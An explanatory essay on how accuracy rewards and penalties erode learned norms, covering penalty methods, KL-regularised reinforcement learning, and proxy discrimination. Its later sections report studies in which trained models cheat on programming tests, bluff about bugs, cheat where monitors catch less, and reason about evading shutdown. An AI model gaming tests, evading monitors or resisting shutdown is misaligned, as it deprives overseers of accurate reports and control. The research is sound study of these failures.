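Engineers don't have to drop the norm when they continue training. They can keep it in the loss as a penalty, and the shape of the penalty turns out to matter a great deal. A quadratic penalty of strength $\mu$ changes the regression's loss to

$$L + \frac{\mu}{2}\,w_2^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad w_2 = \frac{0.32}{0.64 + \mu}.$$

A penalty strength of 1 leaves a weight of 0.195 on $x_2$, a strength of 10 leaves 0.030, and a strength of 100 leaves 0.003. No finite strength brings the weight to zero, because the slope of the penalty, $\mu w_2$, is zero when the model satisfies the constraint ($w_2 = 0$). Raising the weight slightly above zero therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, while it improves accuracy at the full rate of 0.32.

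The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* shows that a quadratic penalty usually misses the constrained optimum at every finite strength. It also shows that, under standard conditions, the strength times the remaining violation approaches the multiplier as the strength grows. In the regression, this product is $10 \times 0.030 = 0.30$ at a strength of 10 and about 0.32 at a strength of 100. An engineer can therefore estimate a shadow price from a model trained with a strong quadratic penalty. Boonen and colleagues' insurance network also uses a quadratic penalty, so if its constraint binds, some dependence on sex should remain at any finite strength.

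As the penalty strength increases, the penalised loss becomes very steep in one direction while staying shallow in others. According to the chapter, many optimisation methods perform poorly on such a loss. In the regression without a penalty, gradient descent is stable for step sizes up to 1.25. With $\mu = 100$ the limit is about 0.02, so learning the weight on $x_1$ takes many more steps.

An absolute-value penalty, $L + \nu\,|w_2|$, behaves differently because its slope is $\nu$ as soon as the weight leaves zero. The minimum is at

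$$w_2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{0.32 - \nu}{0.64}\right).$$

A penalty strength of 0.2 leaves a weight of 0.19, and any strength from 0.32 upwards leaves exactly zero. A theorem in the textbook chapter states that if the strength exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, the constrained optimum is also a local minimum of the penalised loss. Below that threshold, the accuracy gained from a small violation outweighs the penalty.

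A penalty that is too weak to enforce a rule enforces a looser one instead. Suppose the rule allowed a weight of up to $\varepsilon$ on $x_2$. The shadow price would then be $0.32 - 0.64\varepsilon$, which falls as the limit loosens. Stricter constraints likewise have larger multipliers in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024). At $\varepsilon = 0.1875$ the shadow price is 0.2, and 0.1875 is also the weight that remains on $x_2$ under a penalty of 0.2. So the penalty of 0.2 has the same effect as a rule that permits a weight of 0.1875.

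*Everywhere Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that capping the multipliers amounts to relaxing the constraint, and that a lower cap allows larger relaxations. Such caps are common for practical reasons. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) limits the sum of the multipliers on its fairness constraints "for computational and statistical reasons".

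Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong tool for requirements that must be met. A penalty's strength sets the rate at which training trades accuracy for compliance, and only indirectly determines how compliant the model ends up. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty strengths spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 weakest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, and the six strongest pushed it to 75% or more. The run closest to the target met the requirement with 74% accuracy, whereas a model right at the limit could reach 84%. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable strength.

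Their criticism concerns penalties on the constraint function itself, which reward a model for going further than the norm requires. They exempt penalties that apply only to violations, like the absolute-value penalty above. One of their examples shows why the distinction matters when the loss isn't convex. The problem is to minimise $\cos x$ between $0$ and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$. The solution is $x = \pi/6$, with a shadow price of about 0.58. But for every $c$, the weighted sum $\cos x + c\sin x$ is lowest at an end of the interval, either at $x = \pi/2$, which violates the constraint, or at $x = 0$, where $\sin x$ is far below the limit.

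A penalty on the amount by which $\sin x$ exceeds 0.5 does better. Once its strength passes 0.58, gradient descent that starts at $\pi/6$ with small steps stays there. Until the strength reaches about 1.73, however, the lowest penalised loss is at $\pi/2$, where the violation is greatest, and a run that started nearby would end there. A penalty above the shadow price can therefore keep a model from violating the constraint but still be too weak to correct a model that already violates it.

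### When the data change

A penalty that is strong enough on one set of data may be too weak on the next. Suppose an engineer trains the regression with an absolute-value penalty of 0.4, comfortably above the shadow price of 0.32. The weight on $x_2$ is zero. A year later the model is due for further training on new data, in which the coefficient of $x_2$ has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. The shadow price is now $0.8 \times 0.64 = 0.512$. Training with the same penalty takes the weight on $x_2$ to

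$$\frac{0.512 - 0.4}{0.64} = 0.175.$$

The model now violates the norm, even though the norm and the penalty have not changed. With a quadratic penalty of strength 10, the violation would also have grown, with the weight on $x_2$ rising from 0.030 to 0.048.

The old penalty can fail even when the forbidden input becomes no more informative. If inflation raises every outcome by 60%, the coefficients become 1.6 and 0.8, and the noise grows in proportion. The inputs explain the same share of the variation as before, but the shadow price of a unit of weight is again 0.512, and the penalty again fails. A change in the permitted input can also make the penalty fail. If the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ drops from 0.6 to zero while the coefficient of $x_2$ stays at 0.5, $x_1$ can no longer stand in for $x_2$. The shadow price rises to 0.5, and the penalty of 0.4 allows a weight of 0.1 on $x_2$.

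The engineer could not have seen the danger by inspecting the first year's model. An absolute-value penalty gives a weight of exactly zero whether its strength is just above the shadow price or ten times as high, so a zero weight doesn't show how far the penalty exceeds the shadow price. The engineer would have to estimate the shadow price separately for each new dataset, for instance from the slope of the unpenalised loss at the model that satisfies the constraint.

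A very strong penalty would leave a wider margin, but it brings back the numerical problems. The absolute value has a kink at zero, and plain gradient steps overshoot it. With a step size of 0.01 and a strength of 10, each step moves the weight on $x_2$ by about 0.1, so the weight keeps jumping back and forth across zero. For constraints with a tolerance, such as the 70% requirement, a strong penalty on the constraint function can also reduce accuracy unnecessarily. Ramirez and colleagues add that strengths rarely transfer from one task or architecture to another, since their effect depends on the scale of both the loss and the constraint. Instead of using a fixed strength, some methods adjust the multiplier during training.

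### Shadow price and total cost

The shadow price measures how fast the loss falls with the first small violation of the constraint, and the total reduction is the sum over all the small violations. In the regression, the shadow price falls linearly from 0.32 at full obedience to zero at a weight of 0.5. The area under that line is 0.08, which is half the total accuracy loss of 0.16 in mean squared error because the loss function is half the squared error. Multiplying the initial shadow price by the full change in weight would give 0.16, twice the actual reduction in the loss. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that, when their duality conditions hold, such a product is always an upper limit on the gain from loosening a constraint.

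Two norms can therefore raise the loss by the same total amount, even though relaxing each one slightly would reduce the loss at very different rates. The table compares the original regression with two others, in which $x_2$ has a larger coefficient but $x_1$ predicts $x_2$ more closely.

| Coefficient of $x_2$ | Correlation with $x_1$ | Total cost in mean squared error | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
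| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The norms in the first two rows reduce accuracy by the same amount, but the forbidden weight starts to rise four times as fast in the first. An absolute-value penalty of 0.1 holds the weight at zero in the second row but lets it climb to 0.34 in the first. The third norm reduces accuracy four times as much as the first, yet the weight starts to rise at the same rate, and a penalty of 0.32 is enough to hold it at zero in both cases. The total loss of accuracy is thus a poor guide to how hard training pushes against a norm, or to the penalty needed to resist it.

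It is an even worse guide as a percentage of the loss. In the car insurance example, where men's expected claims were €20 higher, equal premiums raised the squared error by only about 0.04%, because claims are mostly luck. But luck is equally large whatever premium the model sets, so on average it contributes nothing to the gradient. Suppose the model has a single parameter for the gap between men's and women's premiums, and training on half the squared error continues without the norm. The gap then follows

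$$d(t) = 20\,\big(1 - e^{-0.24t}\big)$$

in euros. Half of it is back by about $t = 2.9$ and 90% by about $t = 9.6$, and the €500 standard deviation of claims appears nowhere in the formula.

The result is less certain when data are scarce. With 10,000 policies, the standard error of the estimated difference between men and women is about €10, so fine-tuning could settle on a gap well above or below €20. With a million policies, the standard error is about €1, and training would restore the forbidden difference in premiums almost exactly.

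## How reward for accuracy selects answers that break a norm

In the regression, training for accuracy raised the weight on a forbidden input. Reinforcement learning instead makes a language model's high-scoring answers more likely. If the score measures only accuracy, and the few answers that break a norm are accurate more often than the rest, violations become more common even though nobody intended to reward them.

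### How far the answers shift

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) calculated how large this shift is under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. They assume the model can answer a given question in several ways. Each way $a$ has a fixed chance $g(a)$ of success and a fixed chance $s(a)$ of complying with the norm, and training changes only how often the model picks each one. Training maximises the average of $g$ minus the KL penalty.

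To find the best new distribution $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{g(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{g(a)/\beta}.$$

The objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

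Each way of answering thus keeps its old probability, multiplied by the weight $w(a) = e^{g(a)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The new rate of compliance is $E_{\text{ref}}[s\,w]/E_{\text{ref}}[w]$. Subtracting the old rate gives

$$E_{\pi^*}[s] - E_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,\,w)}{E_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

Cho and colleagues state this as an upper limit on the change, but their proof establishes the equality. Everything on the right-hand side describes the reference model, so an engineer could in principle estimate the shift before training. If compliant ways of answering tend to succeed less often, the covariance is negative and compliance falls. If compliance and success are independent, compliance does not change.

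Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers use forbidden information and succeed 90% of the time, while the other 99% obey the norm and succeed 60% of the time. Training multiplies the odds that an answer breaks the norm by $e^{0.3/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds of a violation | Answers that violate the norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1% | 60.3% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35% | 60.4% |
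| 0.1 | 20 | 16.9% | 65.1% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 80% | 84.1% |

The change is very uneven because $\beta$ is in an exponent. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 squares the factor, and violations become the majority at a $\beta$ of about 0.065. The scale of the reward matters just as much. If the engineers gave 10 points for a correct answer instead of 1, a $\beta$ of 1 would have the same effect as 0.1 does here.

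Comparing average success rates can miss the danger, because reward for accuracy can make violations more common even when they succeed no more often on average than compliant answers. Suppose violations are still 1% of answers, but a quarter of them succeed 90% of the time and the rest only 50%. Violations then succeed 60% of the time on average, as compliant answers do, so the covariance between compliance and success is zero. But the formula uses the covariance with $e^{g/\beta}$, which gives far more weight to the most successful answers. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the more successful violations become so common that about half of all answers violate the norm.

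### When the model can recognise a correct answer

The 80% figure depends on the assumption that each way of answering has a fixed chance of success. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) instead attaches the reward to the answer itself, which is either right or wrong, so an ideal model can learn to favour the right answers directly. As $\beta$ shrinks, the best distribution approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. In the example, 0.9% of the original answers are correct but violate the norm, and 59.4% are correct and comply with it. Violations would therefore make up $0.9/60.3$, or 1.5%, of the trained model's answers, however small $\beta$ became.

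Which calculation applies depends on the task. A capable model may be able to work out the answer to a maths problem, in which case it gains little from forbidden information. But whether a driver will have an accident next year depends partly on luck and partly on facts the model lacks, so no amount of training will let it know the answer in advance. The model can raise its success rate only by using better information, and if the best remaining information is forbidden, the first calculation applies.

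Dymetman also warns that real models often can't represent the ideal distribution. Lowering $\beta$ then tends to concentrate the model on a few correct answers, and the share of violations among them could be well above or below 1.5%.

Many engineers now use a very small KL penalty or none. Dymetman mentions recent work that drops the penalty as needlessly conservative for long reasoning. Even *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), which presents a recipe for making models safer, sets it to zero. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favours the old distribution, and the best policy in the example would break the norm every time. Violations then stay low because training is limited and they are rare to begin with.

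### Rare violations

Training can't reward an answer that the model never gives. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If 1% of answers violate the norm, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance ($1 - 0.99^{16}$) of containing at least one violation. In the other 85% of groups, every answer complies, so there is no violation to compare them with.

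Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a formula for the average push that a group of $n$ answers exerts towards one of two kinds of answer:

$$(n-1)\,h\,(1-h)\,\Delta,$$

where $h$ is the share of answers of that kind and $\Delta$ is how much more reward they earn on average. With groups of 16 and a $\Delta$ of 0.3, the push is 0.045 when 1% of answers are violations and 1.1 when half are, about 25 times as strong. When $h$ is zero, there is no push at all.

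A norm can therefore appear stable for a long time and then fail quickly. Suppose there is no KL penalty and each step moves the log-odds of a violation in proportion to this push. Then, as violations rise from 1% to 50%, almost half of the time passes before they reach 2%, and only about an eighth passes after they reach 10%. A model that starts at 0.1% takes more than nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%, so lowering the starting rate delays the failure considerably but doesn't prevent it.

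The calculation treats one question in isolation. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can also change its answers to others. A kind of violation that never occurred on one question may start to appear there after training on others.

### What a penalty has to achieve

Engineers can subtract points for violations, but they usually detect only some of them. If a checker catches a violation with probability $d$ and each caught violation loses $P$ points, the expected reward for a violation in the example is $0.9 - dP$, compared with 0.6 for a compliant answer. The penalty deters violations only if

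$$dP > 0.3.$$

A checker that catches half of all violations needs a penalty above 0.6 points, and one that catches a tenth needs a penalty above 3. If the checker also flags compliant answers with probability $f$, the condition becomes $(d-f)P > 0.3$. If engineers instead withheld the reward from any answer caught breaking the norm, the checker would have to catch more than a third of violations.

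The figure of 0.3 is the shadow price of a limit on the share of violations, meaning that allowing one more percentage point of violations raises the success rate by 0.3 points. A penalty below the shadow price weakens the pressure toward violations but doesn't remove it, as with the fixed penalties in the regression. If $dP$ is 0.2, a violation still earns 0.1 points more on average. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, this raises violations only from 1% to 2.7%, but at 0.02 it raises them to 60%.

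Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether comparing expected rewards predicts where training ends up, using a norm of honesty. In one of their tasks, a small language model judges whether a program has a bug. If it answers that the program is correct, which no test can confirm, it receives $b$ points for certain. If it answers that there is a bug, it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and it receives $r$ points if the input works, which happens with probability $p$. Calling a faulty program correct is a bluff. Comparing expected rewards predicts that honest answers persist when $pr > b$.

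They ran this kind of test under seven conditions, on code, logic puzzles and school maths. When honesty had the higher expected reward at the start of a run, the model never ended up mostly bluffing. In six conditions, they found both a payoff at which honesty collapsed and a higher one at which it survived. The predicted threshold lay between the two payoffs in four of these conditions and slightly above both in the other two.

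Honesty survived below the threshold because the models got better during training at finding inputs that worked. This raised $p$, and honest answers sometimes became worthwhile before bluffing had displaced them. To check this, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original rate of success, so finding better inputs did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty survived in five of the runs with the real checker and in none of those with the random reward.

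The 0.3 gain in the example can change in the same way. If training raises the success rate of compliant answers from 60% to 80%, a violation gains only 0.1, so a much smaller penalty deters it. If the model mostly gets better at using the forbidden information, the gain increases.

Setting the reward for honesty far above the threshold made two code models report bugs in programs that had none. In this setting, honest answers about faulty programs earned three times as much reward on average as bluffs. The share of correct programs the models recognised as correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. A heavy penalty for using forbidden information might likewise make a model avoid information it is allowed to use.

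### Rewards unrelated to the norm

A reward for correct maths has no obvious connection with a rule against giving people harmful information. No answer to a harmful request solves a maths problem, so every answer would score zero and the covariance would be zero. The theory then predicts no change in compliance. But because it treats each question separately, it can't rule out that training on maths changes the answers to harmful requests through shared parameters.

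Cho and colleagues tested the prediction on models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They gave each model 1,418 harmful requests from five collections before and after training. The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after reinforcement learning on maths or code, but rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions.

The average conceals a difference between models that had already learned to refuse and models that hadn't. These are the results for the largest collection, of 1,000 requests:

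| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, taught to follow instructions | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 7B, taught to follow instructions | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 32B, taught to follow instructions | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| 7B, general base model | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
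| 7B, maths model | Reinforcement learning, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| 7B, maths model | Reinforcement learning, maths (another algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| 32B, taught to follow instructions | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| 32B, taught to follow instructions | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

(7B and 32B stand for 7 and 32 billion parameters.) On these requests, the average fall in harmful answers comes entirely from the maths model, which answered most of them harmfully to begin with and so had little of a norm to lose. In the other four reinforcement-learning runs, harmful answers rose by an average of 2.8 points. The rise for the 32B model was 5.8 points, well beyond sampling error. Reinforcement learning on maths and code did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but these figures don't show that it leaves a learned norm intact.

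The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also does not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of how much the model learned. On a hard maths contest, the 32B model improved from 13.3% to 16.7% with reinforcement learning, and to 53.3% and 60.0% with the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may have changed its answers to harmful requests less partly because it changed the whole model less. The general base model is better evidence for the theory, because reinforcement learning raised its score on a set of 500 competition problems from 64.6% to 78.2% but raised its rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 points.

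The KL penalty was too weak to explain why the changes were small. Cho and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. At 0.001, if one way of answering succeeds just one percentage point more often than another, the formula multiplies its relative odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If harmful answers had earned any more reward, the penalty would have done little to keep them from becoming more common. More likely, they earned almost no extra reward, or training ended long before the model reached the optimum that the formula describes.

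Measuring only before and after training can also miss what happens in between. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers publish copies saved during training. The researchers gave the same 76 tasks to 16 of these copies and counted answers that contained reasoning about things like evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. Such reasoning appeared in 38% of answers when reinforcement learning on checkable tasks began, 46% around step 200 and 12% at the end.

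With only 76 tasks, the early rise is within the margin of error, while the later fall is clearer. The two AI judges that scored the answers also agreed on only 55% of them at step 200, compared with 88% at the end. The researchers cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so if the model's reasoning grew longer during training, as often happens, some of the fall could come from answers that ended too early to show the behaviour. Still, the results don't support the idea that a reward unrelated to a norm must steadily weaken it.

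### Rewards for breaking the norm

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, set up the opposite case, in which the reward directly favours violations. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a "constitution" of five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which were easy to track because the original model didn't have them. They trained the model on documents about the rules, then on examples of answers that followed them, and finally by reinforcement learning with an AI judge that rewarded compliance.

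They then rewarded the model for giving harmful information when a request came in one particular format, and penalised it for doing so when the same request came in its ordinary form. They tested the models on 313 requests not used in training.

 The table gives the share of those requests that drew a seriously harmful answer in that format.

| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
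|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Taught the constitution | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Taught the constitution and still rewarded for following it on other requests | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Learning the constitution slowed the rise in harmful answers but didn't prevent it. After 120 steps, the models that had learned it gave harmful answers almost as often as the original model. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on the other requests slowed the rise further, but the rate was still climbing when training ended. A control run suggests that the reward caused the rise. When Khursheed and colleagues replaced the rewarded harmful requests with harmless ones, harmful answers rose only to about 8%, the original model's starting level.

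The rule against harm doesn't itself seem to cause the delay. Khursheed and colleagues also taught a model the constitution without that rule. It too began with under 1% harmful answers, and it reached 58.7% after 60 steps, in line with the 55–64% reached by models that had learned the rule. A plausible explanation is that training had few violations to reward at first. It used groups of 16 answers, and a model that starts at 1% produces far fewer violations than one that starts at 8%.

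A model can learn to give harmful answers even if it gave none in testing. In a further run, the researchers rewarded harmful answers to requests containing a different trigger, for which the original model had given no harmful answers in testing. After 150 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with that trigger. Presumably it occasionally gave such answers during training, when it produced far more answers overall than in the test, or it learned to comply from the milder requests in the same batches.

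In models that had learned the constitution, the written reasoning before 92% of harmful answers included an argument that the rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. Reminding the models of the constitution lowered the rate of harmful answers, but most of the effect of training remained, so forgetting the rules doesn't fully explain those answers.

A second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks, where a model can pass the tests without solving the problem. On one set of tasks that no honest solution can pass, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat. Mixing in questions about the constitution, which made up about a quarter of the training text, didn't reduce the cheating. The questions were single exchanges, while the programming tasks took many steps, so what the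 models learned from the questions may not have carried over to the tasks.

Automatic monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models that had learned the constitution, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. A penalty deters less when violations are less likely to be caught. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 point deters violations when a checker catches half of them, but not when it catches a fifth.

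Some of the teaching survived in behaviour that the reward did not favour. After learning to cheat at programming, the models taught the constitution still gamed written tasks about half as often as the original model. After training on harmful requests, they lied barely more than before on a test of honesty, while the original model lied more. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, but the one for America often weakened, even in runs whose reward was unrelated to it.

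Khursheed and colleagues had also expected that the reasons behind the rules might matter. One version of the constitution gave no reasons, another told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from the interests of America. After the opposing training, the three versions led to similar rates of harmful answers and cheating. We would expect this from the covariance formula, since the reward depends on the answer and not on the model's reason for following a rule. A reason can help only if it changes which answers the model gives at the start of that training, and all three versions started with very few violations.

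These results come from one modest-sized model, and the researchers taught it each version of the constitution only once, so they could have missed small differences between the versions. They also deliberately made the reward extreme. Half of the requests in each batch used the special format, and in ordinary training a reward would rarely favour violations so consistently.

### Choosing inputs by their score

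A reward for accuracy can also favour violations when nobody trains the language model. In *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents, which are language models that can run code and act on the results, built models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The prediction was due at admission, but the data also included length of stay, procedures and complications that doctors recorded later, and using those entries breaks a leakage norm.

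Each agent chose the inputs and aimed for the highest AUC on validation data. In some runs the instructions didn't specify when the prediction was due, while in others they required the agent to predict at admission and use no later information. The table shows how many runs used at least one forbidden input.

| Agent | Tested | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
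| GPT-4o | August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The experiment shows that an agent looking for the highest score will often pick forbidden inputs if nothing in its instructions rules them out. The language models' parameters stayed the same throughout, so these choices came from selection by score rather than weight training, and the experiment doesn't show a learned norm eroding.

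A simple procedure with no language model also makes this choice. Bao and colleagues ran forward selection, which starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the validation score most. It selected every forbidden input in all 10 runs, and on average the first one entered at about the third step. It chose the same inputs when they replaced the AUC with a measure that depends more on how many of the flagged patients die.

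Forward selection resembles reinforcement learning with $\beta$ at zero. It always takes the input with the highest score, however small the advantage, because nothing else in the procedure offsets a gain in accuracy. On real records of 430,731 hospital admissions, forward selection chose the forbidden inputs even though they raised the AUC by only 0.07.

Stating the rule worked much better in September than in August. The improvement can't confidently be attributed to newer models, because Bao and colleagues also changed the software around them and the full August logs no longer exist. Ten runs without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 31%. The three Claude runs show that an agent can avoid the forbidden inputs without an explicit rule. Claude checked that these inputs raised the AUC, then left them out because they wouldn't be available at admission.

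## How forbidden information returns by other routes

A model can meet a constraint exactly and still use the information that the norm forbids. In the regression with one forbidden input, the best model that meets the constraint puts no weight on $x_2$, but its weight on the permitted input $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.3. The extra 0.3 partly substitutes for the missing weight on $x_2$. The constraint doesn't rule this out because it restricts only the weight on $x_2$.

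Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have true coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$, a model without $x_2$ fits the data best with

$$w_1 = b_1 + b_2\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)},$$

which here gives the 1.3. It is a bias for a researcher who wants to know what $x_1$ does by itself, but an improvement for anyone who only wants good predictions. If the weight on $x_1$ stayed at 1, the mean squared error would be 0.25 above the unconstrained optimum, and at 1.3 it is only 0.16 above. So $x_1$ recovers 36% of the accuracy that the norm would otherwise take away, and 36% is the square of the correlation between the two inputs.

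The extra weight on $x_1$ restores the same share of the unequal treatment. When $x_2$ is one unit higher, $x_1$ is on average 0.6 higher, so the extra weight raises the prediction by $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. This is 36% of the 0.5 that an unrestricted model would have added for that unit of $x_2$.

By the time the model reaches its constrained optimum, training has already raised the weight on $x_1$ as far as it helps. The rule doesn't erode afterward, so someone who watches for a later rise in violations won't see one.

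A *proxy* is a permitted input that is useful partly because it carries forbidden information. In the regression, $x_1$ is a proxy for $x_2$, although most of its weight is unrelated to $x_2$.

### Banning the proxies too

Lawmakers sometimes respond by banning the obvious proxies as well. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids health insurers and employers to use family medical history and visits to a genetic counsellor, as well as genetic test results. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that such bans are effective against people who deliberately look for a proxy, but not against machine learning. A model trained on enough data will find another proxy for the genes, such as membership of an online group. It might also combine location, browsing and shopping data in a way no regulator would think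 to ban.

Suppose a rule forbids a model from using a trait but allows inputs that are useful only because they correlate with it. An input with a correlation of 0.8 recovers 64% of the accuracy that the trait would have added, and one with a correlation of 0.3 recovers 9%. A model with both inputs relies mostly on the stronger one. If a regulator then bans the stronger input, the best weight on the weaker one rises to about 2.6 times its previous value.

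One weak proxy is still a poor substitute, but a model may have many. If $k$ inputs each have correlation $r$ with the trait, and are otherwise unrelated to one another, together they recover

$$\frac{k r^2}{1 - r^2 + k r^2}$$

of the lost accuracy.

| Inputs with a correlation of 0.3 | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 20 | 66% |
| 100 | 91% |

Twenty unremarkable inputs together supply slightly more of the forbidden information than the strong proxy on the banned list. Real inputs overlap, so more of them would be needed to recover the same amount. If only three or four such inputs were left, the ban would remove more than half of what the strong proxy supplied. Prince and Schwarcz's argument is therefore a good one for models with a great deal of data on each person, but much weaker for a tariff with a dozen rating factors.

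They also think the danger depends on why the forbidden trait predicts the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease whatever else is true of the person, so no other fact makes it redundant, and any data that reveals it would make a model without it more accurate. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Insurers have found care hard to measure, but devices that record how someone drives (telematics) could largely replace sex as a predictor by counting sudden stops. In another of their examples, an employer has a legitimate reason to want tall workers, but the model has no data on height. It might then infer applicants' sex from what they watch on Netflix and use it as a proxy for height, which would be unnecessary if the model had their heights.

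Adding a direct measurement of whatever the forbidden trait was standing in for removes the reason to use a proxy, much as cystatin C made race unnecessary in some kidney equations. But adding a lot of loosely related data about people's habits makes the trait easier to reconstruct.

### What makes an input a proxy?

Almost everything about a person correlates slightly with sex, so correlation alone would make nearly every input a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz propose a stricter test, which counts an input as a proxy only if it loses predictive power when the forbidden trait is added to the model. Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model included each applicant's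 genes, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Adding race instead would probably leave its predictive power unchanged, so it isn't a proxy for race, even though most of the customers charged more would be Black.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman thinks Prince and Schwarcz's test misses the most familiar case. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), she imagines a bank whose algorithm has no data on race but uses zip codes to predict who will repay a loan. Zip codes also reflect income and wealth, so they would still predict repayment even if the model had data on everyone's race. She concludes that zip code would not count as a proxy for race under the test, although many people would say it is.

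Her objection works if a proxy's predictive power has to come *only* from the forbidden trait, which is how she reads Prince and Schwarcz. But they write that it must come from the trait "at least in part". By that definition, the zip code is a proxy for race if adding race to the model reduces the zip code's weight at all. The test then gives an amount instead of a yes or no, and in the regression that amount is 0.3 out of 1.3.

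Hellman compares the statistical account with two others. On an explanatory account, an input is a proxy if a history of injustice explains its connection with the trait. This covers zip codes in segregated cities but probably not the Facebook group, since people with a genetic risk would seek each other out even in a perfectly just society. On the account she finds in US constitutional law, an input is a proxy only if someone uses it with the intention of selecting by the trait. Gradient descent has no intentions, so if nobody planned it, a model could reconstruct sex from a thousand inputs without using any proxy in this sense.

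Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, breaks the competing definitions into their elements. An input has the *capacity* to be a proxy if one can recover the trait from it, and a model *uses* the input if the input affects its predictions. An input can meet one condition without meeting the other. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that a photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, but this doesn't mean that every model trained on faces uses skin colour against anyone.

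Tschantz adds two further elements about why the model uses the input. The model may use it because it carries the trait, or because someone has removed the trait. He gives cases where only one of these holds. A model that needs to reach a certain accuracy might switch to an expensive input after the trait is removed, even if that input is unrelated to the trait. Other models use every helpful input, so they would use a proxy whether or not the trait was available. Tschantz doesn't choose among the definitions, and concludes that "proxy discrimination" names a cluster of related concerns.

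A causal definition comes from Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. For them, a proxy is something that the protected trait influences and that people have decided should not affect the prediction. A predictor $R$ is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy $P$ to a different value by hand would leave the distribution of its predictions unchanged:

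$$\Pr(R \mid do(P = p)) = \Pr(R \mid do(P = p')) \quad \text{for all } p,\, p'.$$

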